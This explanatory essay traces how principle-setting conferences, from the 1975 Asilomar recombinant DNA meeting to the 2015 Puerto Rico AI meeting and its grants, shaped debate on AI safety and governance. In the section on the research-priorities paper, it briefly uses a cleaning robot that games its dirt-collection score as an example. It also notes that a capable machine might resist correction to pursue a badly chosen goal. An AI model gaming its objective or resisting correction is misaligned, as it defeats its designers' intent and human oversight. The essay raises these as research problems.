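# How principle-setting conferences have shaped the debate on AI safety and governance

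## What a principle-setting conference is and how it can influence a debate

On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions of public policy, published the Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence. According to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the principles came out of a meeting that King Charles III called at Dumfries House in Scotland that September and the confidential discussions that followed.

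A principle-setting conference is a meeting held to agree on a text about how people should develop or govern a technology. The convener chooses the guests and usually writes the first draft. The guests argue over the draft and settle on a final version by a rule such as a vote with a threshold, unanimity, or the convener's judgement of what they will accept. The model was a 1975 meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California, where biologists met to decide how to proceed with recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. The practice took hold in artificial intelligence (AI) from 2015 and is now a regular part of the debate on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and on AI governance, the laws, norms and institutions that steer the technology.

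Principle-setting conferences differ from several similar gatherings and texts. At a scientific conference, people present results, but nobody asks the audience to endorse a common statement. A few people write an open letter, and others sign or decline, usually without deliberating together. In a treaty negotiation, participants represent states and aim to create obligations under international law. The Council of Europe's convention on AI enters into force only after five ratifications, three of them by member states, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization works through standing committees and writes requirements detailed enough for an auditor to check.

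It is not always clear which gatherings count as principle-setting conferences. The Puerto Rico conference on AI in January 2015, for example, ended in an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed (Belfield, 2020, *Activism by the AI Community*). Management scholars have a wider category, the "field-configuring event", that covers most of these gatherings. Lampel and Meyer (2008), in *Field-Configuring Events as Structuring Mechanisms*, define it as a short gathering, in one place, of people from different organisations and professions, with ceremony, unstructured time for talk, and a shared attempt to make sense of where the field is going. The last part of their definition matters most here, which is that participants leave with contacts and reputation they can use elsewhere. Conversations at dinner may therefore matter as much as the text the conference produces.

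### How a meeting can matter

The most modest claim for a conference is that it put a question on the agenda. Agenda-setting is influence over which questions people treat as worth discussing, as distinct from which answers they accept. A meeting can have this influence even if the guests disagree on everything of substance, because officials, journalists and funders can see from the programme what respected people will give up three days for. Timing helps. Belfield, drawing on earlier work on when expert groups persuade governments, lists five favourable conditions:

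- The issue is uncertain and prominent.
- The experts have access to decision-makers.
- Respected data exist, and the experts' goals fit existing institutions.
- The policy process is at an early or technical stage.
- The experts are credible and more united than their rivals.

Belfield judges that AI researchers met these conditions, and that their activism in 2015 shaped how governments later discussed safe and beneficial AI. He worked at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects), so he is describing a movement he belongs to.

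Conveners also set an agenda by leaving things out. In October 2023 St George's House, a consultation centre at Windsor Castle, held a two-day discussion of the threats and opportunities of AI, with working groups on misinformation, social disruption, dangerous activities and lawmaking. The organisers deliberately omitted existential risk and bias from the framework, according to its *AI – Threats and Opportunities Consultation* (2023). The guests could not easily reverse that choice once they had arrived.

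A conference can also change what people know about each other. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, knows that the others know that, and so on. Suppose ten researchers each worry privately about some risk, and each would say so in public if she could count on four colleagues to back her. None has heard the others mention it, so each assumes they are unconcerned and keeps quiet, and her own silence misleads the rest.

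Suppose a pollster writes to each of the ten separately with the true figure, ten out of ten. Each now knows that the other nine are worried, but not that they also received a letter. Each stays silent because, as far as she can tell, the others still believe they are alone and will not back her if she speaks up.

Suppose ten people who share a concern about a risk, but are reluctant to raise it first, attend a conference. The convener puts the subject on the programme and asks each of them for their view. Once all ten have answered aloud, each knows that the other nine agree, and that everyone else in the group knows it too. Each can now speak in public and count on support. They have learned about one another's views, but nothing new about the risk itself.

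Something close to a two-person version of this happened in AI research. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), a guest's account of the 2017 conference, reports a speaker's story about a postdoctoral researcher who studied AI safety in secret so that his professor would not find out, and who later learned that the professor was doing the same. The guest also saw the weakness of the mechanism. He thought the conference had done a great job of creating common knowledge that everyone valued this research, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". If only three of the ten researchers worry and the other seven applaud politely, all ten may go home believing that everyone worries. That shared belief would be false, so it would not strictly be common knowledge, but it may be just as effective at getting people to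 speak openly and funders to give money.

There is unusually good evidence for a third effect, on contacts, though it comes from another field. In 2012 the American Political Science Association cancelled its annual meeting at less than 48 hours' notice because of Hurricane Isaac. The full programme had already been published, so Campos, Leon and McQuillin, in *Lost in the Storm* (2018), could identify the people who would have met. They compared them with participants in earlier years and in a similar political science meeting that the storm did not affect, a sample of 17,467 academics. The cancellation cut a person's likelihood of later writing a paper with another participant by 16%. The lost partnerships were between people at different institutions, the kind a conference ought to help.

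Campos and colleagues also cite a field experiment on grant applications at Harvard Medical School. At an information event about a grant, organisers randomly assigned researchers to small brainstorming rooms. The researchers were 75% more likely to apply for a grant with someone from their own room than with someone from another. Neither result transfers directly to a meeting of invited guests, many of whom already know each other. Still, if an hour in a randomly assigned room can lead to joint grant applications, several days with funders present plausibly can too. The Slate Star Codex account mentions participants at Asilomar talking about the lucrative grants they had won for safety research.

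Finally, a conference can supply wording for people who draft policy. They reuse existing text partly to save time and partly because wording that others have already accepted is safer to propose. The clearest cases come from intergovernmental bodies. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) describes how the G20 group of large economies based its AI text on the principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The European Union's AI Act, which is legally binding, refers to non-binding ethics guidelines that the European Commission had published earlier, and the OECD principles informed Scotland's AI strategy, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix* on international principles.

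### Soft law

Nearly all the texts that such meetings produce are soft law, meaning written norms that no court or regulator enforces but that may guide conduct or later legislation. In *"Soft Law" Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Marchant also counts private standards, codes of conduct, professional guidelines and certification programmes as soft law, and he regards the lack of direct enforcement as its core weakness. Tech Monitor reported that researchers at Arizona State University had found 634 AI soft-law programmes from 2001 to 2019, about 90% of them from 2017 or later.

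States choose soft law because it is easier to agree on, intrudes less on their sovereignty, and lets them adjust when they do not yet understand the problem. Treaties are slow to take effect. The Council of Europe opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* notes that 18 countries and the European Union had signed it by March 2026, but that it was still not binding on anyone.

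States may also prefer a declaration to a treaty because the penalty for breaking it is smaller. Guzman (2003) points out that formal treaty status, compulsory dispute settlement and monitoring all make a promise more credible by increasing the penalty for breaking it. But the other parties often gain little when a state is penalized, so the penalty is a loss to the group as a whole. In an invented example, states break a declaration in 20 cases out of 100 and lose 1 unit each time, for a total loss of 20. A treaty raises the penalty to 10 units and halves the breaches to 10, for a total loss of 100. The treaty is better only if preventing those ten breaches is worth more than the extra 80 units, or 8 units per breach. States that expect to break a rule occasionally, or that doubt whether the rule is right, may sensibly prefer the declaration.

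Firms have similar motives and some of their own. A company earns credit on the day it signs and can decide later how much to spend on compliance. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examines promises that 15 AI companies made to the United States government in 2023. It describes how a company that expects no penalty may decline to join, claim to take part but do nothing, carry out only some of the measures, or carry them out in ways that outsiders cannot verify.

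Soft law can have real force. The Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* gives the example of stem cell research, where leading journals require researchers to show that they follow agreed standards, and a scientist who cannot publish has no career. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) makes the same distinction for governments, classing a "should" as enforceable only when the body that issues it has enforcement powers. A conference has no such powers and disbands when the event is over, so its principles can constrain people only if a journal, funder, customer or regulator adopts them.

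### Five questions to ask of a meeting

These features suggest what to find out about any particular meeting.

- **Who convened it?** Conveners pick the guests and frame the first draft, and they have purposes of their own. Lampel and Meyer mention Prince Albert, who championed London's Great Exhibition of 1851 as a showcase for British industry and also as part of a campaign to win acceptance from the British public. A convener needs some standing that rivals will respect. In Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), an AI researcher at the University of Surrey puts the King's success down partly to the appeal of Buckingham Palace and partly to Britain's position outside the contest between the United States and China.
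- **Who came?** Organisers often describe a meeting as multistakeholder, which means that it involves several kinds of participant, such as companies, academics, governments and civil society. The word describes variety, and a varied group can still be lopsided. The contributors to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) come from companies, universities, research institutes and a national cybersecurity team, but most of the organisations are Chinese.
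- **What was the decision rule?** The organisers of the 2017 Asilomar conference kept only principles that at least 90% of participants supported, as the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains. In a room of 100, eleven people could sink a sentence under that rule. Under unanimity one person could, and where the convener decides, perhaps nobody. The easier it is to block a sentence, the stronger the pull towards wording that offends no one.
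- **What does the text commit anyone to?** The verbs are a good guide. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), states "affirm" that AI "should" be safe. A government that ignored the sentence would break no law. A promise by a named company to publish a named document by a given date is also soft law, but an outsider can check whether the company kept it.
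- **What followed?** This covers later texts, laws, institutions, grants and changes in conduct, and it is much the hardest of the five to answer.

### Why influence is hard to prove

A meeting influenced a debate if the debate would have gone differently without it. Campos and colleagues were able to study a group of people who had planned to meet but were prevented by chance, when Hurricane Isaac struck. No AI conference was cancelled in a similar way, so the only evidence is a sequence of events, and the same people, money and news might have produced the later events anyway.

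Belfield's chronology shows why it is hard to credit the Asilomar conference of January 2017 with the more than a dozen sets of AI principles that followed it. The movement was already growing. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in August 2016, and the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and non-profits, in September 2016. Crediting the Puerto Rico meeting of January 2015 instead raises the same problem, because a group on fairness and accountability in machine learning had started a month earlier. Asilomar may have prompted the surge in soft law after 2017, but it is equally plausible that many people were alarmed at the same time by the program AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and by the spread of machine learning into ordinary products.

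Lampel and Meyer hold that fields give rise to such conferences, which then shape the fields. They also warn that organisers often miss their aims. People write fewer histories of conferences that changed nothing, so conferences in general look more influential than they are. *On Melting Summits* is a useful corrective because it tries to explain why a long series of United Nations climate conferences failed to bring meaningful change.

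Some kinds of evidence support a claim of influence better than the order of events does. A participant may testify that she changed her research after a particular conversation, or a grant record may name the meeting. Shared wording can also help if it is distinctive. The European Commission's guidelines and the OECD principles both call for transparency and accountability, but almost any committee on the subject would do the same, so the overlap proves little. An explicit citation, like the AI Act's reference to the Commission's guidelines, shows that the drafters knew the earlier text, but not whether they would have written a different law without it.

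## The 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA as a model

The 1975 Asilomar meeting is one of the few cases in which a recommendation can be traced from a conference draft to a binding rule for scientists. It is also the precedent people cite most readily. According to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, new technologies from CRISPR gene editing to AI have each prompted people to ask whether this is "another Asilomar moment".

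### From one experiment to a worldwide pause

In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, and his colleagues joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause cancer, to bacterial DNA. They planned to insert the product into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, another biologist, heard of the plan from one of Berg's students and telephoned Berg to say how dangerous he thought it was. Berg consulted colleagues and dropped the plan. Grace (2015) tells the story in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on AI risk. When MIRI released the study, it explained that it wanted to find out whether the conference deserved its reputation as a successful act of prevention, and what it might teach about AI (MIRI's *New report* (2015)).

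In June 1973 Herbert Boyer told a conference of nucleic acid researchers about a method that made it far easier to join DNA from any two organisms. The hazard now depended on what many other laboratories did, not only on Berg's decision about his own experiment. The participants voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, which set up a committee under Berg.

On 26 July 1974 the committee published its answer as a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974). The committee asked scientists throughout the world to join them in putting off two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not already carry. The second would link DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The eleven signatories admitted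 they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to consider setting up an advisory committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. A route from the meeting to an enforceable rule had therefore been proposed seven months before the Asilomar conference.

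Nobody had the power to enforce the pause. The National Library of Medicine's history *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as the first voluntary moratorium in science and says that everyone observed it, although many scientists protested.

### The meeting

The conference ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues) gives a total of 155 participants: 83 from American research, government and industrial institutions, 51 from comparable institutions abroad, and 21 from the news media. It does not divide the first two groups by profession, but most of those present were scientists, chiefly molecular biologists, and four were lawyers. *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) gives slightly lower figures of about 150 people, including 16 journalists.

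The organisers invited people the session chairs had picked, people doing or planning recombinant DNA research, and experts who could help assess the hazards. They did not seek official government representatives. Reporters could listen to the debate, but the organisers promised participants that the tape recordings would serve only as an archive, and later asked the Academy to forbid copying them.

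On the last evening Roger Dworkin, a law professor who had asked Berg for a place on the programme, explained the legal liability that scientists and their institutions could face if recombinant DNA hurt someone. Berg later told Grace that the legal session had changed the outcome dramatically, because people who had planned to carry on with their work realised they might be liable.

The organisers drafted a provisional statement at the end of the third day. By Grace's account, they planned to present it as their own paper, without a vote, because they expected to lose one. On the final morning Sydney Brenner, one of the organisers, asked for a vote and Berg gave way. The participants went through the draft, proposed amendments and voted by show of hands. One observer never saw more than five or six hands go up in opposition.

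After a large majority had settled the principles in public, the organisers redrafted the text in private to reflect the votes and the written comments they received afterwards. Some participants disliked the changes. The Academy's executive committee approved the result on 20 May 1975.

### Matching containment to risk

The final text of the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) appeared in June 1975. It recommended that most of the research resume under two principles. Researchers should build containment into the design of every experiment, and they should match its strength to the estimated risk as closely as possible.

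The organisers turned the second principle into a scale with four levels, and assigned kinds of experiment to each.

| Level | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Lab coats, prompt disinfection, no eating, drinking or smoking |
| Low | Cloning DNA from cold-blooded vertebrates, if the product is not dangerous | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that produces aerosols |
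| Moderate | Cloning DNA from warm-blooded vertebrates, especially primates | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, negative air pressure, weakened bacteria |
| High | Extending the antibiotic resistance of a highly virulent human pathogen | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of exhaust air and waste, bacteria shown by rigorous tests not to grow outside the laboratory |

A fifth group of experiments was too dangerous for any facility of the time. Berg and his co-organisers wanted scientists to defer cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of culture that could make a harmful product.

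Physical containment uses barriers such as air locks and gloves. Biological containment uses bacteria, and carriers for the inserted DNA, that cannot survive or spread outside the laboratory. The organisers allowed more of one to make up for less of the other. For instance, an experiment with purified DNA from a virus that does not cause cancer needed a moderate-risk facility with the carriers then available, but could move to a low-risk one when safer bacteria and carriers arrived. This gave anyone who wanted cheaper, faster experiments a reason to help develop safer bacteria, and some participants began designing them in unscheduled workshops at the conference.

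Berg and colleagues presented these proposals as provisional. They wanted strict standards at first, regular reassessment, and looser rules if the hazards proved smaller than feared. They had no authority to impose them and could only urge scientists to follow them until national bodies issued codes of practice. An NIH advisory committee was already at work, and a British working party had reported to Parliament in January 1975, a month before the conference. Some rules would probably have arrived without Asilomar, though perhaps later and with less support from the people who had to follow them.

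The NIH issued its guidelines in 1976, and the Embryo Project Encyclopedia credits the conference for them. Scientists had to follow the guidelines to receive NIH money, and some private funders imposed the same condition. Since the NIH paid for most of the research, the guidelines bound nearly every academic biologist in the field. Companies were free to ignore them, but Baltimore told Grace that they complied anyway.

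### What the organisers left out

David Baltimore, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had the first twenty minutes of the opening morning to explain the meeting's history and aim, according to the programme (National Academy of Sciences, *International Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, 1975). In the opening session, he told participants that they were not to discuss using the new techniques for weapons or for genetic engineering, whose human applications many people feared.

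The organisers have given more than one reason. Sheldon Krimsky, whose social history of the controversy Grace quotes, reports Baltimore's argument that genetic engineering was so full of values and political motives that it would confuse the technical discussion. Berg told Grace that the participants felt they had no control over germ warfare, and thought it better to deal with the immediate problem than with every ethical dilemma that medicine might later face. In 1995 Berg and his fellow organiser Maxine Singer added that time had been short and that such applications were speculative and far from imminent.

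If the first meeting left out values because time was short, a second could have discussed them, whereas treating values as a distraction from technical work would keep them out of every meeting of this kind.

People were already discussing these subjects by 1975. The history *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* recounts that Berg debated the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering with about eighty people at a summer school in Sicily in 1971. By 1973, American medical journalists were defending the new biology against fears of "human genetic engineering", a phrase that *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* traces through the press of the period. One of the conference's working groups wrote a warning about military uses and recommended a treaty to ban them.

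### The case for the meeting

The organisers judge the conference by its results. Scientists resumed their research under rules that set laboratory requirements for each experiment and loosened as evidence accumulated. By 1995, Berg and Singer wrote, most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and good high schools taught them. Berg also believes that scientists won public trust by drawing attention to dangers in their own work before anyone else did, and that the reporters' presence kept the meeting from looking secretive.

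Grace largely confirms that the effort met its intermediate goals. The pause held, the participants agreed on recommendations, scientists built weakened bacteria, and laboratories followed the guidelines. She also identifies a benefit that did not depend on the risk being real. The new techniques had drawn in biochemists who had never handled dangerous microbes and who pipetted by mouth and poured cultures down the sink. The guidelines forced them to learn safer habits.

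Grace is more guarded about whether the conference achieved its ultimate goal. The feared hazards turned out to be close to non-existent, so the conference probably prevented no disaster. It is also unclear whether the precautions would have been enough if the hazards had been real, since the weakened bacteria proved hardier than their designers believed. Grace gives a hypothetical case in which organisms escape about once a month and better procedures halve the rate. The procedures would halve the harm from an organism that causes a stomach ache, but if the first escape would destroy civilisation, they would delay the disaster by only about a month.

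### The case against

Krimsky objects that the scientists defined the problem as the hazards of experiments they themselves wanted to do, and so neglected commercial uses and deliberate misuse. He also criticises the organisers for declining to publish a dissenting working group's view at length beside the main recommendations. He thinks they feared that visible disagreement would invite outsiders to take control.

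Other critics have made a broader point about framing. The historian Charles Weiner wrote that the focus in 1975 was "on the means, not the ends", in a passage quoted by GMWatch (2025), a campaign group critical of genetic engineering. Susan Wright, a historian of science, has argued that the participants reduced a political issue to the technical problem of containing accidents. She also attributes the later loosening of controls partly to industrial pressure and a friendlier political climate, which complicates the organisers' account that the rules were relaxed as knowledge grew.

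Benjamin Hurlbut of Arizona State University, who calls the meeting "near-mythic", argues in *Taking responsibility* (2025) that its main legacy was an approach to self-regulation rather than its particular rules. Under this approach, scientists govern themselves and thereby keep public trust and secure the benefits of a technology. He and Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, have argued that later fights over genetically modified crops reopened questions the scientists at Asilomar had set aside. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, by an organiser of one of the themes at the 2025 anniversary meeting, offers some support for this. He writes that people came away from 1975 equating physical containment with safety, an idea that is of little help with a crop or microbe meant for release.

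Some participants complained too. Stanley Cohen, who had helped to develop the technique and signed the 1974 letter, thought people with contrary views were afraid to voice them. He voted against letting the organisers write up a "consensus" afterwards and saw only two others vote with him, the Nobel laureates James Watson and Joshua Lederberg. If Cohen is right, the lopsided votes are weaker evidence of agreement than they look, since everyone could see how everyone else voted. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that scientists also tended to consider their own experiments safe and other people's risky.

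Berg and Baltimore reply that the meeting succeeded because they confined it to scientific questions. They point to stem cell research, where an attempt to copy Asilomar failed because the dispute was about morals. Berg wrote in 2004 that the organisers had expected society to deal with the issues they left out as these became "imminent and estimable".

This is a fair defence of the agenda as a way to reach agreement in four days, but it does not answer the complaint about who was missing. Experts in public health and ecology could have discussed containment without raising moral questions, and Berg and his co-organisers conceded in 1975 that molecular biologists did not usually study how microbes survive in the wild. Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, also count against the idea that lay people had to stay out. The city council imposed its own ban on the research and then set up a board,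 mostly of non-scientists, to oversee it.

The promise to handle the remaining issues later is harder to defend, because nobody at Asilomar was responsible for deciding when one of them had become imminent or for calling the next meeting.

### Later meetings on the same model

Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* defines an "Asilomar" as a process in which scientists call for a moratorium on their own research until a meeting can sort out the issues. Few of the meetings that use the name fit that definition, and the 2017 conference on AI does not.

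In March 2010 Margaret Leinen of the Climate Response Fund brought more than 150 scientists and engineers to Asilomar, along with lawyers, environmentalists and disaster relief workers, to discuss climate intervention. Climate intervention means deliberately altering the climate to counter global warming, for example by reflecting more sunlight. The organisers followed the 1975 conference in focusing on how to limit the risks of experiments, but they opened the meeting to a wider range of people, partly to avoid accusations of conspiracy.

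The recommendations came out that November. They called for research that serves the collective well-being of society and the environment, international coordination, government oversight with public involvement, exchange of plans and data, and regular independent assessment. Unlike the 1975 recommendations, which specified whether a biologist's experiment needed an air lock, these principles did not specify whether a climate researcher should spray a given amount of material into the air. The field also did not depend on one funder that could make the principles a condition of its grants.

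The 50th-anniversary meeting, "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology", took place from 23 to 26 February 2025. The historian Luis Campos and the synthetic biologist Drew Endy, with support from the Science History Institute, gathered 300 people from six continents, according to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* in the Los Angeles Review of Books. Inf'OGM (2025), a French publication on genetically modified organisms, reports that the programme included biological weapons, which had been off limits in 1975, and the combination of AI with biotechnology.

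The 2025 participants wrote "entreaties", calls for dialogue and recommendations on particular subjects, instead of trying to agree on a single statement. The organisers accepted any entreaty that at least 10% of those attending endorsed, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. With 300 people present, 30 endorsements were enough, and two contradictory entreaties could both be accepted. Such a low threshold suits agenda-setting, because a worried minority can put its subject on the record, but it gives regulators little help in choosing between proposals.

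The participants' concern about AI was how it might affect biological risk. Some of the entreaties address dangers where AI and biotechnology meet, and MIT Media Lab's *Kevin Esvelt and the Spirit of Asilomar* mentions mirror life among them, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary cells. The Los Angeles Review of Books essay says AI could "turbocharge" the hostile use of biotechnology. Later sections take up a different worry, the loss of human control over AI systems themselves.

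Despite the wider guest list, civil society groups, scientists and academics issued an open statement during the meeting disputing the democratic legitimacy of any proposals it might produce, according to GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025). A participant writing for ISAAA AfriCenter, a biotechnology information centre, reported being one of the few Africans there.

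### What made the 1975 rules enforceable

The 1975 conference sets a demanding standard for later meetings, and most of what made its rules effective came from outside the conference. An inspector could check compliance because the text named kinds of experiment, equipment and even a volume of culture. The NIH could withhold money from scientists who ignored the guidelines, and its advisory committee could revise them. NIH officials have revised them nearly 30 times. The participants also had a strong motive to agree, since their most exciting experiments were on hold until they did.

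Grant money only partly explains this compliance, however. Scientists observed the 1974 pause before any funder required it, and companies followed the guidelines even though they had no grants to lose. Grace attributes this to social pressure and, for the companies, also to commercial incentives. Fear of lawsuits and legislation also encouraged compliance.

Such pressure works best in a small field whose members know each other. The astronomer Martin Rees, whom Grace cites, suspects that a voluntary consensus would be harder to reach today because competition and commercial pressure are more intense. Grace finds two other differences from AI in 2015: the risks in biology were immediate, and eminent biologists had raised the alarm themselves.

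## How long-term AI risk entered the research agenda, 2008 to 2015

Early warnings about long-term AI risk came mostly from outside the field, whereas the biologists who warned about recombinant DNA in 1975 were doing the experiments themselves. When leading AI researchers met to discuss the risk in 2009, they mainly wanted to reassure the public. In 2015 many prominent researchers signed a letter calling for research on how to keep AI beneficial, and a donor funded a first round of that research.

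### The AAAI panel

In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers. He commissioned a panel to study AI's long-term effects on society and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI asked the panel to consider the prospect that computers would match or surpass human intelligence, respond to fears that people would lose control of them, and think about whether researchers needed guidelines.

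The panel's 25 members, including the chairs, were well-known AI researchers such as Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Tom Mitchell. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist, was not a member, though his writings on a coming "singularity" were among those it reviewed. The panellists worked in three subgroups, by email and telephone, for several months, and 19 of them then met at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) summarised the results that August.

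David McAllester's subgroup discussed popular fears about AI. The main one was the intelligence explosion, an idea that goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. Once a computer can design a computer more intelligent than itself, the new machine can design an even better one, and repeating this process may produce machines far more capable than humans.

Milind Tambe's subgroup was originally titled "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing", but the report lists its subject as shorter-term challenges. These included privacy, machines that can explain their reasoning, smooth handovers between automatic and human control, and malware that might one day study its victims. David Waltz's subgroup considered who should be liable when an autonomous system does something costly that nobody foresaw, and how people would respond to machines that imitate feelings.

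Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. McAllester's subgroup suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. The chairs did not give those reasons or report a vote or probability, so it is unclear whether the members thought an explosion was impossible or only unlikely, or how many disagreed. Some panellists did want technical work to define an intelligence explosion and estimate its likelihood. The members also agreed that it would be valuable to find better ways to verify how complex systems might behave.

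The chairs chose Asilomar partly for its association with the 1975 meeting of biologists, but they thought the two meetings were alike only in the scientists' sense of responsibility. The biologists had faced a sudden new power, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing. The panel's report was still interim when Horvitz and Selman (2012) reprinted it three years later as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs*. The panel did have a successor in Stanford University's long-running study of AI and society, which *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces to the panel.

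### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer organisation founded in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from technology, convened the next large meeting on the subject. Its founders included Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who already gave money to groups working on existential risk. FLI was new and run largely by people from outside AI, so it had little standing with AI researchers. To gain some, it recruited established researchers to the meeting's scientific organising committee. The eleven members included Horvitz and Selman, the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI.

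The conference, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", ran from 2 to 5 January 2015 in San Juan. Guests came by invitation, and the organisers kept the event quiet until it was over, according to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They admitted no journalists and applied the Chatham House Rule, which normally lets people use what they hear at a meeting but not say who said it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) describes a stricter version, under which talks could not be shared without the speaker's agreement. Researchers could therefore take a strange-sounding worry seriously, or dismiss it, without the press reporting what they said. As a result, outsiders have the programme and many of the slides, but little record of who disagreed with whom.

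Almost 80 people appear by name in the caption to the conference photograph. Machine-learning researchers such as Richard Sutton and Ilya Sutskever met people who had worried for years about superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. Among those worried were the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Vinge, absent in 2009, attended, as did at least five members of the AAAI panel. Economists, lawyers and moral philosophers made up much of the rest.

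Google was heavily represented among the industry guests. The biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) include at least eleven people who worked for Google or for DeepMind, which Google had bought a year earlier. None of the listed speakers or panellists represented a government.

The organisers approached the contentious subject gradually. Saturday began with an overview of law, economics, human-level AI and the long-term future, and the evening session covered jobs and wages. On Sunday morning the guests debated whether and when anyone would create human-level AI. The organisers left questions about the machines' goals until the afternoon, when Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, spoke in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Monday's sessions covered law and ethics. Each main session lasted three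 hours and combined a few short talks with a panel discussion. On two afternoons the guests also had more than two hours to meet in small groups or relax on the beach.

### The letter and its research agenda

The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), Bostrom's research group at Oxford, reports that an open letter circulated at the conference. FLI published the letter shortly afterwards. People expressed agreement by signing, so no single person could veto a sentence. The signatories included the founders of DeepMind and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft.

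The letter was easy to sign, both for researchers who cared only about the reliability of driverless cars and for people who feared human extinction. It described the possible benefits of AI as huge, called for research on how to obtain them while avoiding "potential pitfalls", and said that AI systems must do what people want them to do. It did not mention superintelligence or extinction.

The attached research-priorities paper was more explicit and gave both of them something to work on. It grouped the technical work under four headings, which a household cleaning robot can illustrate.

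- Verification asks whether engineers built the system as specified. They might try to prove that the robot never exceeds a set speed.
- Validity asks whether the specification was right in the first place. A robot that earns a point for every gram of dirt it collects could empty its bag on the floor and start again, meeting its specification perfectly.
- Security is about keeping outsiders from manipulating the robot.
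- Control is about whether people can still stop or correct the robot once it is running.

The paper considered these four problems first for existing systems and then for systems that might outperform people at most tasks. Control is a very different problem in the second case, because resisting correction may help a capable machine achieve a badly chosen goal. The paper also listed economic questions, such as how to forecast and soften the effects of automation on employment, and legal and ethical ones, including privacy, autonomous weapons and liability for driverless cars.

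This arrangement did much to make the long-term questions respectable. Computer scientists had studied verification and security for decades, and the 2009 panel had already endorsed research on verification. The paper presented the control of superhuman machines as a harder version of this familiar work. But a signature on the letter is therefore very weak evidence of how seriously the signatory took the problem of controlling such machines.

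### Musk's gift and the first grants

On 15 January, ten days after the conference ended, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, which had helped to organise the meeting, announced that Musk would give $10 million for research. Most of the money would go to technical work and the rest to fields such as economics, law and policy (CSER, 2015). FLI ran the programme and opened a competition for the first $6 million.

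Open Philanthropy, then a grantmaking project of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had sent a staff member to Puerto Rico and followed the competition closely. It added $1,186,000 because it decided that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015). Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, was one of its advisers on the applications.

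On 1 July 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced 37 winners of its AI safety grants from nearly 300 applicants. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) put the planned total at about $7 million, while FLI's later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million.

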